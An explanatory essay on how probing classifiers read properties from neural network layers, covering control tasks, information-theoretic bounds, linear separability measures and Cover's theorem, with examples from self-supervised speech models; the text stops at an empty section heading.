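# How the geometry of neural network layers affects what probes can read, with evidence from speech and audio models

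## What is a probe, and what does its score measure?

A probe is a small classifier or regressor that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to find out whether they can read some property of the input from that activity. If the input is a second of recorded speech, the property might be the vowel, the speaker or the pitch of the voice. Probing is a form of post-hoc analysis, which means that researchers study the network after it has been trained and do not change its weights.

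A network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them according to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes a new list, called its activations, to the next layer. The activations form a vector, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number (768 in a typical small speech model). The points for a set of inputs are the layer's representation. In a probing study, the weights are frozen and only the probe is trained, so the points stay fixed. How well the probe learns depends on how far apart the classes are and how widely the points in each class are spread.

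### From activations to a score

The researcher runs inputs with known labels through the frozen network and saves the vectors that one layer produces. The researcher then fits a linear classifier, the probe, to part of this data. For a vector *h*, the probe computes softmax(*Wh* + *b*), where *W* has one row of weights per class, *b* is an offset, and the softmax turns the class scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to lower the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe assigns to the correct label, averaged over examples. For a single example, the loss is 0.69 if that probability is 0.5 and 0.01 if it is 0.99. The researcher scores the trained probe on held-out examples, which were not used in training, and repeats the procedure for the next layer.

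Alain and Bengio (2016) gave probes their name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They point out that fitting such a probe is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. They also warn that when a layer has very many features, a probe can have enough parameters to fit even random labels, which makes its score on the training data meaningless.

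The method has hardly changed since. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) studies language models at successive stages of training. For each layer, it averages the vectors over all the tokens of a text (a simple form of pooling), trains one binary linear classifier for 50 passes over the data, and reports test accuracy.

Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the probe labels correctly. It overstates a probe's performance when one class is common: if 90% of the frames in a recording are silence, a probe that always predicts "silence" scores 90%. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy of each class. For two-way decisions, many papers instead use the AUC, or AUROC, which is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. It equals the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example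 above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For a numerical property such as pitch, the usual score is R-squared. *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) writes it as 1 − MSE/Var, where MSE is the mean squared error of the predictions and Var is the variance of the true values. Always predicting the mean gives about 0, and a bad probe can score below 0 on held-out data.

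None of these numbers means much alone. *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov's (2021) critical review of the method, gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8, which can't be judged high or low without a comparison. The score depends on the probe, the probe's dataset, the network and the network's training data. Researchers therefore compare it with a floor, such as the score from always guessing the most common class or from running the same probe on a network with random weights, and sometimes with a ceiling, such as the score of a model built for the task.

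### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a layer has only two dimensions, and three speakers each say "yes" and "no". The "yes" vectors are at (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), and the "no" vectors are at (4, 1), (4, 3) and (5, 2). The cloud of points that each class forms in the layer is called a class manifold. The two classes are linearly separable because the vertical line x = 3 has every "yes" on its left and every "no" on its right. In a layer with 768 dimensions, the boundary is a hyperplane, which is flat and has one dimension fewer than the space.

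The margin is the gap between the two clouds, measured across the best separating line. Here it is 2. If the "yes" at (2, 2) moved to (3.5, 2), a line at 3.75 would still separate the classes, and a probe could still label all six training points correctly. But the margin would shrink to 0.5, and a fourth speaker with a slightly unusual voice could easily land on the wrong side. Training accuracy can be perfect in both cases, but accuracy on held-out data may differ.

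In other arrangements, no straight line can separate the "yes" points from the "no" points. For example, the "yes" points might be at (0, 0) and (2, 2), and the "no" points at (0, 2) and (2, 0). The midpoint of both pairs is (1, 1), so a line with each pair on its own side would need to have (1, 1) on both sides. A linear probe therefore fails, even though the word is just as recoverable as before. An MLP probe, which has one or more hidden layers and can draw curved boundaries, can separate the four points.

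### How powerful should a probe be?

Probing developed in language research and computer vision at about the same time. Belinkov traces it to two groups who in 2015 trained classifiers on word embeddings (one fixed vector per word) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Alain and Bengio applied the idea to every layer of image classifiers and found that the classes became more linearly separable in deeper layers. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. Probes have since been used for more than diagnosis. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes their use in monitors that watch deployed language models for misuse or deception.

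Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed how much a probe's score can depend on the probe itself rather than on the vectors it reads. They worried that a flexible probe, given enough labelled examples, might learn the task by itself from whatever the vectors contain. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains that a probe could do this by recognising each word and memorising its label. A part-of-speech probe could, for instance, learn that "walk" goes with "verb" without finding anything grammatical in the vector.

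To measure this, Hewitt and Liang built control tasks. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the real task's set of 45, and relabelled every occurrence of the word in the corpus with that tag. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe can only identify each word and memorise its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model whose vector for a word depends on the sentence around it.

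| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes score almost the same on the real task. On the control task, the large MLP probe memorised nearly everything, so its 97.3% on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorised a lot.

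Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe relies on word identity in the first layer, where it is easier to identify. An untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's context-free word vectors reached 96.3%. Hewitt and Liang compare probes to "craftspeople", whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

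Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, drew the opposite conclusion, that researchers should use the strongest probe available. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about the label. Any real probe falls short of the ideal one and underestimates that amount, so a better probe gives a closer estimate. On this view there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes it. They also object to penalising memorisation, because a good part of knowing a language is memorising its words. The ideal solver of a control task is a look-up table with no trained parameters, so a researcher who picks probes by selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising.

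Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments show a problem with this position. They trained deep MLP probes in eleven languages on BERT, another language model with context-dependent vectors, and on fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. In theory, BERT's vectors cannot hold less information about part of speech than the word alone does. Yet in six of the eleven languages, the estimate was slightly lower for BERT than for fastText. They attributed this to finite training data, which kept the probe from learning to extract all the information in the vectors. They concluded that the field needed a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction", but did not offer one.

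Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, score a probe by the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors. If the probe needs great complexity to reach its accuracy, the message is longer, so the score reflects both accuracy and complexity.

Accuracy on a control task depends on the vectors as well as the probe, because some vectors make a word's identity easier to recover than others do. This is a weakness of selectivity, since the argument for control tasks only holds if success on random labels comes from the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works through prompts to the language model. The probe reached 74.48% accuracy on a part-of-speech control task, although other tests in the paper had suggested that it learned little by itself.

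Dimofte, Bau and colleagues note in *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (November 2026) that there is still no consensus on probe complexity, so they report both linear and MLP probes. When predicting the next move of a language model navigating a grid, the linear probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.800 and the MLP probe 0.860, where chance is 0.25. Controls are also no longer limited to single words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies states from different positions in a chain of reasoning, where position alone could reveal the answer. One of its controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. Selectivity, or AUROC minus control AUROC, averaged 0.284 and 0.263 in the two models tested. A speech study could similarly shuffle labels among recordings that share a feature such as speaker or word.

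Much of the disagreement comes from confusing how much information a layer contains with how that information is arranged. Pimentel and colleagues are right that a weak probe is a poor way to measure the amount. But its weakness is useful for studying the arrangement, because a linear probe succeeds only if a flat boundary can separate the points. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that simple probes may reveal something about the structure of the encoded information. The linear probe is therefore the main tool for questions of geometry, and the MLP probe shows what the linear probe misses.

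### How speech models turn sound into vectors

A self-supervised speech model is an encoder that learns from unlabelled audio. The best-known ones have similar designs. They take in a waveform with 16,000 samples per second and pass it through seven convolutional layers, which slide small filters along the signal. These layers shorten the signal by a factor of 320, leaving one vector, called a frame, every 20 milliseconds. Each frame is computed from about 25 milliseconds of sound. The frames then pass through a stack of transformer layers, 12 in the usual small version and 24 in the large one, where every frame takes in information from all the others. One second of speech becomes about 50 vectors at every transformer layer. A phoneme probe can take the frames one at a time, but a speaker probe usually needs a single vector for the whole recording, which requires pooling the frames.

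All these models learn by predicting something about hidden stretches of frames from the surrounding sound. *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduced a model that trains with about half the frames hidden. The model rounds each convolutional output to an entry in a learned inventory of up to 102,400 sound units. For each hidden frame, it has to pick the true unit from a set that also contains 100 distractors. The distractors come from the same utterance, so recognising the voice helps little.

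Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) trained HuBERT to classify hidden frames instead of picking the right one from a set of candidates. They first sorted frames into 100 clusters by their MFCCs, a standard summary of the sound spectrum, and trained the network to predict each hidden frame's cluster. They then clustered the vectors from that first model's sixth transformer layer into 500 groups and trained again on the new labels.

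WavLM is trained on the same kind of target as HuBERT, but with some of the input corrupted. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) mixed noise or a second voice into part of some recordings and kept the labels from the original speech. To predict those labels, the network has to separate the main speaker from the added sound. Chen and colleagues intended this to preserve information about speakers that word recognition alone does not need. They also changed the transformer and increased the training audio from 60,000 to 94,000 hours, so a difference between WavLM's and HuBERT's probe scores can't be attributed to the corrupted input alone.

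*data2vec* (Baevski, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) trains a network to predict continuous vectors instead of sound units. It uses two copies of the network, a teacher and a student. The teacher, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the student's, processes the complete recording. The student receives the recording with some frames hidden and is trained to predict, at each hidden frame, the average of the teacher's top eight layers. This average reflects the whole utterance because the teacher processes the complete recording.

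HuBERT and WavLM end in a linear projection and compare its output with one stored vector per cluster. This is close to building a linear probe into training, so training pushes their top layers to make the clusters linearly readable. Training data2vec involves no classes, so any flat boundary between phonemes in its layers is a by-product.

### Four claims that a score can seem to support

If a probe for a property such as phonemes scores well on a layer, we might say that the layer "represents" that property. "Represents" can mean four different things: the property is present in the layer, it is linearly readable there, it dominates the layer, or the network uses it.

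Presence is the weakest of these claims. It holds if any probe beats the proper controls, so the failure of a linear probe does not refute it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) stresses this point, citing a nonlinear, kernel-based probe that recovered sentence structure more accurately than linear probes in several languages. Linear readability is the narrower claim that a flat boundary suffices, and a linear probe tests it directly.

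A property is dominant when it accounts for much of the variation in a layer, but a probe can score highly on a property that accounts for very little. Suppose two equally common classes centre on 0 and 1 along one axis, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each centre, while all points scatter along a second axis with a standard deviation of 10 for unrelated reasons. If the scatter is bell-shaped, a linear probe makes fewer than one error in a million, yet the axis it relies on holds about a quarter of one per cent of the total variance. A method that looks only at the directions of largest variance would miss the classes entirely. Reconstruction scores, by contrast, give extra weight to high-variance directions, as Spiridonov and colleagues found for the R-squared they use to measure how well a layer's input can be rebuilt from its output.

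A probe by itself provides no evidence that a network uses the information the probe reads, because use is a causal claim and the probe plays no part in the network's computation. The philosophical paper *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) illustrates the difference between carrying information and using it with a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the city's streets and about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but its owner uses only the information about the streets to get around. Belinkov reports a similar result in neural networks. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which every example had the same value of some linguistic property, so the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' vectors.

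To show that a model uses a property, researchers have to change its activations and watch the output. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026), an audit of language models on engineering sketches, separately tests what a linear probe can decode, what shows in the model's answers, and whether changing or steering the activations has any effect. Interventions have given mixed results in the studies that Belinkov reviews. Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) nudged a language model's activations in the direction indicated by a probe for singular and plural, and the model got better at making verbs agree with their subjects. Elazar and colleagues (2021) erased properties such as part of speech by removing every direction that a series of linear probes had found. They could erase a property that probes had read with high accuracy without doing much harm to the model's predictions.

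## How can a later layer be easier to probe when it holds no more information?

A layer computes its output from the previous layer's output, so it cannot add information about the input. This is the data processing inequality. If *X* is the input, *Y* is its label and *Z* is any function of *X*, then I(*Z*; *Y*) ≤ I(*X*; *Y*), where I is mutual information. Yet probe scores often rise with depth, which seems to contradict the inequality.

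Alain and Bengio pointed out this conflict in their original paper on probes. Their example is a classifier that decides whether a photograph of the savannah contains a lion. The answer is at most one bit, and the pixels already contain it. They print the photograph next to a hexadecimal dump of the image. The dump holds more information than the picture, but a person can find the lion quickly only in the picture. They conclude that networks produce representations that are convenient for computation, which is different from having more information.

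Their experiment on handwritten digits supports this. They put a probe before and after every operation in a small network. Before training, when the weights were random, the probes' error already fell from 8% to 2% across the layers. The biggest improvement came at the first ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Random weights hold no information about digits, so the layers can only have rearranged the information already in the image.

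### How much information do layers lose?

The inequality allows a layer to keep all the information in its input, and some networks do. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that standard text-generating transformers are almost always injective, meaning that different prompts produce different vectors. In such a model, every layer holds the same total information about the prompt. The proof assumes smooth activation functions and randomly initialised weights, and it still holds after any finite number of training steps. In billions of comparisons on six language models, they found no two prompts with the same vector. They also recovered prompts exactly from a layer's vectors, working left to right and trying vocabulary entries until one reproduced the vector at each position. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026)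 notes that there is only one correct answer and that the difficulty is computing it efficiently.

The proof does not extend to speech encoders, whose input is continuous, or to networks with ReLUs, which can map many inputs to one output. Spiridonov and colleagues measured how well a linear decoder could rebuild each layer's input in nine image classifiers. In seven of them, excluding layers with one-pixel filters, R-squared fell from close to 1 at the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the last. More powerful decoders recovered more, so these scores are lower bounds on how much of the input can be recovered.

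The inequality applies to a whole layer, but many probes read only part of one. Suppose a layer has one number per frame, and each recording has two frames. Recordings of one class have the values 1 and −1, and recordings of the other have 0 and 0. Both pairs average to 0, so a probe that reads only the average can't distinguish the classes. A ReLU turns the first pair into 1 and 0, which average to 0.5, and leaves the second pair unchanged. A probe can now distinguish the classes from the average, although the layer as a whole gained no information. A single frame can also gain information, because attention brings it in from other frames.

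*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, treats probe performance as an approximation to mutual information and concludes that each layer adds new features while preserving old ones. The vector for one row of a table can gain new information, because it draws on other rows. But the whole layer holds no more information than the one before it, so "new" can only mean newly accessible to the probe.

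### A layer that loses information and becomes easier to probe

The exclusive-or (XOR) problem is small enough to work through by hand. Class A consists of the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), and class B of (0, 1) and (1, 0). As with the similar square in the previous section, no line separates the classes. A linear probe can therefore reach at most 75% accuracy, by drawing a line that cuts off one corner and gets three of the four points right.

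We now add a layer with two units, *h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) and *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1). The table shows the weighted sums first, then the values after the ReLU.

| Input | Class | After the sums | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | A | (0, −1) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 1) | A | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| (0, 1) | B | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | B | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

In the output, *h*₁ − 2*h*₂ is 0 for both points of class A and 1 for both points of class B, so the line *h*₁ − 2*h*₂ = 0.5 separates the classes.

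If the four inputs are equally likely, they carry 2 bits of information. The layer has only three distinct outputs, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, which carry 1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/2 × 1 = 1.5 bits. The lost half bit distinguished (0, 1) from (1, 0), which have the same label. The label carries 1 bit, all of which is present both before and after the layer.

The layer loses information in one step and makes the classes separable in the next. The sums merge the two class B points, which loses the half bit, and leave all the points on one straight line with class B in the middle, so a linear probe would still get only 75%. The ReLU then bends the line without merging any more points, and the bend makes the classes linearly separable. This would work even without the loss of information. With a third unit, ReLU(*x*₁), the layer would keep both bits, and *h*₁ − 2*h*₂ would still separate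 the classes.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) define information for cases like this in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They start from intercepted messages in code, which have high mutual information with the enemy's plans but are useless to someone who cannot decrypt them. Their measure, V-information, depends on a chosen family V of predictors, such as all linear probes. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) writes this as I_V(*X* → *Y*) = H_V(*Y*) − H_V(*Y* | *X*). The first term is the lowest cross-entropy the family can reach when predicting *Y* without *X*, and the second is the lowest it can reach with *X*. If V includes every possible function, the result is ordinary mutual information. If V is restricted, processing *X* can increase V-information, so the data processing inequality no longer holds.

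For linear probes, the XOR inputs have 0 bits of V-information about the label, because the classes balance exactly and a linear probe reaches its lowest cross-entropy by assigning every point a probability of 0.5. After the ReLU layer, the V-information is 1 bit. The mutual information with the label is 1 bit both before and after the layer.

Whether processing helps an observer depends on what the observer could have done without it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), which studies observers with limited computing time, notes that the gain from a deterministic function is bounded if a short, fast program can invert it. Similarly, a linear probe can undo some transformations by adjusting its weights.

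### Why the gain needs a nonlinearity

An affine map T(*x*) = *Mx* + *b* cannot make two classes linearly separable if they weren't already. Suppose a hyperplane separates the classes in the output, so that some function *v*·*y* + *c* is positive for one class and negative for the other. Substituting *y* = *Mx* + *b* gives (*M*ᵀ*v*)·*x* + *v*·*b* + *c*, a linear function of the input with the same values, so the classes were already separable in the input. An affine map can destroy separability if it merges points, but not if it is injective, which requires the columns of *M* to be linearly independent. In that case, for every boundary in the input with normal vector *w*, there is a *v* with *M*ᵀ*v* = *w*, which gives the same boundary in the output.

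Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, extended this result to classes that are only partly separable. They choose a target class A and a competing class B, and consider every halfspace (all points on one side of a hyperplane) that contains the whole of A. Their directional linear separability measure, or D-LSM, is

s(A, B) = 1 − (smallest possible number of B points in such a halfspace) / (number of A points).

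The measure equals 1 exactly when a hyperplane separates the classes. For the XOR points, any halfspace that contains both points of class A also contains at least one point of class B, so the measure is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. The two sums in the layer above are not injective because they merge points. The measure falls to 0 after these sums, then rises to 1 after the ReLU. With the third unit added, the affine step is injective and the measure stays at 0.5 until the ReLU.

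The order of the classes matters. Suppose one stray B point lies in the middle of a cluster of ten A points, while the other B points are far away. The stray is the only B point that a halfspace containing all of A has to include, so s(A, B) is 0.9. A halfspace containing all of B has to extend into the middle of A, so s(B, A) can be much lower.

D-LSM is never higher than the best accuracy of a linear classifier. A halfspace that contains all of A and *k* points of B makes *k* errors among all the points, whereas D-LSM divides *k* by the size of A alone. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses an earlier measure, the largest share of A–B pairs that a single direction puts in the same order. This share is the AUC of the best linear score, and it can exceed the best linear accuracy, although the paper states that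 it cannot. For example, if one class lies at 3, 5 and 6 on a line and the other at 1, 2 and 4, eight of the nine pairs (89%) are in order, but the best threshold classifies only five of the six points (83%) correctly.

Wei and colleagues proved that an injective affine map leaves D-LSM unchanged. They also derived a test that can guarantee, before the activation function is applied, that it will raise D-LSM. They take the best halfspace and calculate the farthest the A points could move across its boundary. Any B point that must end up beyond that limit is certain to be outside. If all the B points that were already outside meet this condition, D-LSM rises by at least the number of newly excluded points divided by the size of A.

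To check the guarantee, they generated two-dimensional data with 40 points per class and a D-LSM of 0.6. They shifted and scaled the points in 102 ways and applied ReLU or one of two smooth alternatives, GELU and SiLU. This gave 18,360 cases, and they computed the exact result for each. The condition on previously excluded points held in 8,202 cases, and the true gain was at least as large as the guaranteed gain in all of them. In 5,841 cases, the test guaranteed an improvement even though the classes did not become fully separable.

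Failing the test means little for the smooth functions, GELU and SiLU, because most of the B points they newly excluded had failed it. At most 26% of those points had passed for GELU, and at most 17% for SiLU. Nonlinearity doesn't always help. In one set of data, D-LSM fell in 17.65% of the ReLU cases, 3.92% of the GELU cases and 2.94% of the SiLU cases. Some shifts made every coordinate negative, so the ReLU mapped all the points to zero.

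Affine maps still matter, because they determine where the nonlinearity bends the space. Wei and colleagues showed this with pairs of units that compute *g*(*x*) and −*g*(*x*). The two outputs sum to zero before the activation function, but afterwards they sum to ReLU(*g*) + ReLU(−*g*), which is the absolute value of *g*. For XOR, if *g* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1, this absolute value is 1 for class A and 0 for class B. The team built such layers for 600 random test cases with starting values between 0.6 and 0.9. The affine step left every value unchanged, and the activation function raised them all to 1.

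Their evidence from a trained network is harder to interpret. They examined the first block's feed-forward layer, an affine expansion followed by a GELU, in an image transformer trained on 200 classes. After training, their search found a perfect boundary for 7 classes before the GELU and for 177 after it. The search can miss boundaries that exist. The vectors after the GELU also have 76,800 dimensions for 100,000 images, and a hyperplane can usually separate even randomly labelled points in that many dimensions. The counts may therefore reflect how easy boundaries are to find rather than how many classes are separable.

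Finding the boundary is a separate problem, and even a linear map can make it easier. In *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, Turgeman and Tirer (2025) studied two normally distributed classes and a classifier that assigns each new point to the nearer class average, estimated from training data. No processing can improve on the ideal classifier, which knows the true averages. But they proved that for any finite, balanced training set, projecting the data onto fewer dimensions lowers the approximate error rate, as long as the projection keeps the direction between the classes.

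Suppose the class centres are four standard deviations apart and there are ten training examples per class. Their formula then gives an error of about 27% in 768 dimensions and about 7% after a projection to 50 dimensions. The ideal classifier has an error of 2.3% in both cases. A later layer could therefore be easier to probe just because it has less irrelevant variation, even if it makes no new boundary possible.

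### What a probe's loss says about mutual information

Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, used these ideas to explain probe scores in speech models. Their account starts from the cross-entropy loss. If a probe assigned the true probability of each label given the vector *h*, its average loss would be H(*Y* | *h*), the uncertainty about the label that remains once the vector is known. Wrong probabilities add a penalty that is never negative. Since H(*Y* | *h*) = H(*Y*) − I(*Y*; *h*), it follows that

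H(*Y*) − loss = I(*Y*; *h*) − penalty ≤ I(*Y*; *h*).

H(*Y*) depends only on how common each label is, so lowering the loss raises the left side. Training a probe therefore maximises a lower bound on the mutual information. With two equally common classes, H(*Y*) is 1 bit, or 0.693 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If the probe's loss is 0.1 nats, the layer holds at least 0.593 nats, or 0.86 bits, of information about the label.

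The bound holds for the average loss over all possible data, but estimates from a finite sample can violate it. *Ordered V-information Growth* reports that such estimates are too high even for simple probes. It corrects them by subtracting the estimate for vectors and labels that are independent of each other, which resembles using a control task.

The same equation explains how a probe's score can peak in the middle of a network. The mutual information can only fall or stay level from layer to layer, but the penalty can rise or fall. Suppose the mutual information at three successive layers is 3.0, 2.9 and 2.7 bits, and a linear probe's penalty is 1.5, 0.5 and 0.9 bits. Subtracting the penalty gives estimates of 1.5, 2.4 and 1.8 bits. The rise to 2.4 comes entirely from better separability, and most of the drop to 1.8 comes from worse separability.

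The derivation does not require the probe to be linear. Choi and colleagues point out that fine-tuning the layers above a given layer amounts to using them as a large probe. This larger probe estimates the same quantity, usually with a smaller penalty.

Accuracy is a much looser guide to information than the loss. Under Choi and colleagues' bounds, a probe with 90% accuracy on two balanced classes can give any estimate up to 0.9 bits. The estimate can even be negative if the probe assigns the correct label a probability as low as 0.01 when it is wrong. Accuracy gives a valid lower bound through Fano's inequality, which limits how often a predictor can be right with the information available. For ten balanced classes, 90% accuracy implies at least 2.5 of the possible 3.3 bits. *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling* (2026) uses this kind of bound for image networks, with the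 warning that it depends on linear separability and isn't intrinsic to the representation.

### The test on XLS-R

Choi and colleagues tested their account on the smallest version of XLS-R, a multilingual relative of wav2vec 2.0. This version has 24 transformer layers. They used recordings in six languages and kept only the more frequent labels, which left 76 words and 99 phonemes. They extracted the audio of each word or phoneme, ran it through the model and averaged the frames. They compared linear probes with fine-tuning at each layer. For words, they also trained an MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units at five layers.

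For words, the linear probe's estimate of mutual information peaked in the middle layers. Fine-tuning gave higher estimates, and the MLP probe's estimates were in between. More flexible probes could still extract the information in later layers, which is good evidence that the linear probe's estimate declined there largely because words became harder to separate linearly. The fine-tuning estimate also dropped steeply near the top, but few layers are left to fine-tune at that point, so the drop could come from the smaller probe rather than from lost information.

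For phonemes, the linear estimate did not peak in the middle layers. Choi and colleagues suspected that task difficulty explained the difference, so they repeated the word experiment with only the most frequent words. As they removed rarer words, the peak faded, but fine-tuning still recovered roughly the same share of the label information. The best layer for a linear probe therefore depends partly on which labels a researcher includes.

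Choi and colleagues assume that the true information never rises with depth, but this need not hold when the frames are averaged, as the two-frame example above shows. Some of the early rise in the word estimate could therefore be a real gain in the information the average contains, rather than that information becoming easier to probe. A probe that reads all the frames could help distinguish these explanations.

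### Does the margin belong to the layer or to the probe?

D-LSM is 1 for every layer in which two classes are linearly separable, so it can't be used to compare those layers. Choi and colleagues proposed using the margin to measure how good such a layer is. Suppose *f*(*x*) = *w*·*x* + *b* is above 0 for every point in one class and below −*d* for every point in the other, so *d* is the margin. Their theorem is that, for balanced classes, the linear probe's estimate is within e^(−*d*) nats of the true mutual information.

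One step of their proof uses an inequality for convex functions in the wrong direction, but the result is correct and follows from the cross-entropy. If the probe gives the first class the score *f*(*x*) and the second class −*f*(*x*) − *d*, the correct score is more than *d* above the wrong one for every point. With two classes, a lead of *g* gives a loss of log(1 + e^(−*g*)), so every loss is less than log(1 + e^(−*d*)), which is less than e^(−*d*). Because the classes are separable, the true information is log 2. The estimate is log 2 minus the average loss, so its error is the average loss.

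Without a limit on the probe's weights, the theorem can't rank layers, because *d* is in units of the probe's output and grows when the weights are scaled up. If *d* is 0.1, the theorem allows an error of up to 0.90 nats, which is useless because the label contains only 0.693. Multiplying *w* and *b* by 100 raises *d* to 10 and lowers the maximum error to below 0.00005, although the layer and the boundary are unchanged. Scaling up the weights in this way guarantees an almost perfect estimate for any finite set of separable points.

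A limit on the length of *w* solves this. The distance between the classes in the layer, measured at right angles to the boundary, is at least *d* divided by the length of *w*. If *w* has length 1, *d* is an actual distance between points. If the length of *w* is at most *B*, the largest possible *d* is *B* times the width of the widest gap, and the guaranteed error is e^(−*B* × gap). In the XOR layer, the gap is 1/√5, or about 0.45. A probe in the middle of that gap gives an estimate of 0.29 bits with weights of length 1 and 0.98 bits with weights of length 10, although the layer holds 1 bit about the label either way.

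In practice, training usually limits the weights indirectly. Choi and colleagues, for example, stopped training early and used an optimiser whose default settings pull weights towards zero. Their experiment compared probes and tasks but did not measure margins, so it does not test the theorem.

Comparing layers also requires a common scale, because multiplying all of a layer's activations by ten makes the gap ten times wider. Researchers can divide the gap by the typical distance of the vectors from their mean. Even then, an injective affine map can widen or narrow the gap by stretching some directions more than others, although it cannot change D-LSM. A probe with limited weights or limited training data can therefore score differently on two layers that contain the same information and are both perfectly separable.

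## Which geometric properties let a linear probe separate classes?

A linear probe can separate classes because a layer groups the points of each class together, or just because the layer has so many dimensions that a hyperplane can divide the points in almost any way. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, worked out how separable points are because of the number of dimensions alone. The journal version followed in 1965, and researchers now call the result Cover's theorem.

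### How many labellings can a hyperplane separate?

Suppose a layer holds *P* points in *N* dimensions, and each point can belong to either of two classes. There are 2^*P* ways to label the points. A hyperplane through the origin can separate exactly

C(*P*, *N*) = 2 × [(*P*−1 choose 0) + (*P*−1 choose 1) + … + (*P*−1 choose *N*−1)]

of these labellings, where "*n* choose *k*" is the number of ways to pick *k* things out of *n*. The points must be in general position, which means that every set of *N* or fewer is linearly independent. Points with a little random noise in every direction almost always meet this condition. An offset works like one extra dimension, so a probe with an offset can separate C(*P*, *N* + 1) labellings.

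For four points in a plane and a probe with an offset, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 labellings, out of 16, that the probe can separate. If the points are the corners of a square, the two that it cannot separate are XOR and XOR with the classes swapped.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof. Suppose a hyperplane separates *P* labelled points and we add one more. If some separating hyperplane can pass through the new point, tilting it slightly puts the point on either side, so the old labelling leads to two new ones. Otherwise it leads to only one. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through a given point removes one degree of freedom, so C(*P*, *N* − 1) of the old labellings have such a hyperplane. Therefore C(*P* + 1, *N*) = C(*P*, *N*) + C(*P*, *N* − 1), and repeating this step produces the sum above.

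For points in general position, a linear probe without an offset can separate every labelling if there are no more points than dimensions, and exactly half of the labellings if there are twice as many. In high dimensions, the share it can separate drops abruptly from nearly all to nearly none as points are added. The layers of large speech models typically have 1,024 dimensions, so a linear probe with an offset can fit any labelling of 1,025 speech frames, or about 20 seconds of audio, if the frames are in general position. It can fit more than 99.9% of the labellings of 1,900 points, but fewer than 0.1% of the labellings of 2,200.

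This supports Alain and Bengio's warning about training scores, which are weak evidence unless there are many more points than dimensions. The image transformer in the previous section had only about 1.3 points per dimension, so its counts of separable classes were hard to interpret.

The theorem also covers curved boundaries if the formula for the boundary is linear in its weights. A quadratic probe on a 768-dimensional layer has 296,065 weights, so it can fit any labelling of that many points in suitably general position, which quantifies the concern that a flexible probe can memorise its task.

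Cover also asked when the training points determine the label of a new point. The label is ambiguous if two hyperplanes that both separate the training points put the new point in different classes. For random labellings in many dimensions, nearly every new point is ambiguous until there are about two training points per dimension. At four per dimension, a third of new points are still ambiguous. Cover noted that this calculation ignores "bunching according to category". The points of a class usually do bunch together in a trained network, so a theory of real layers has to account for this.

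### From points to class manifolds

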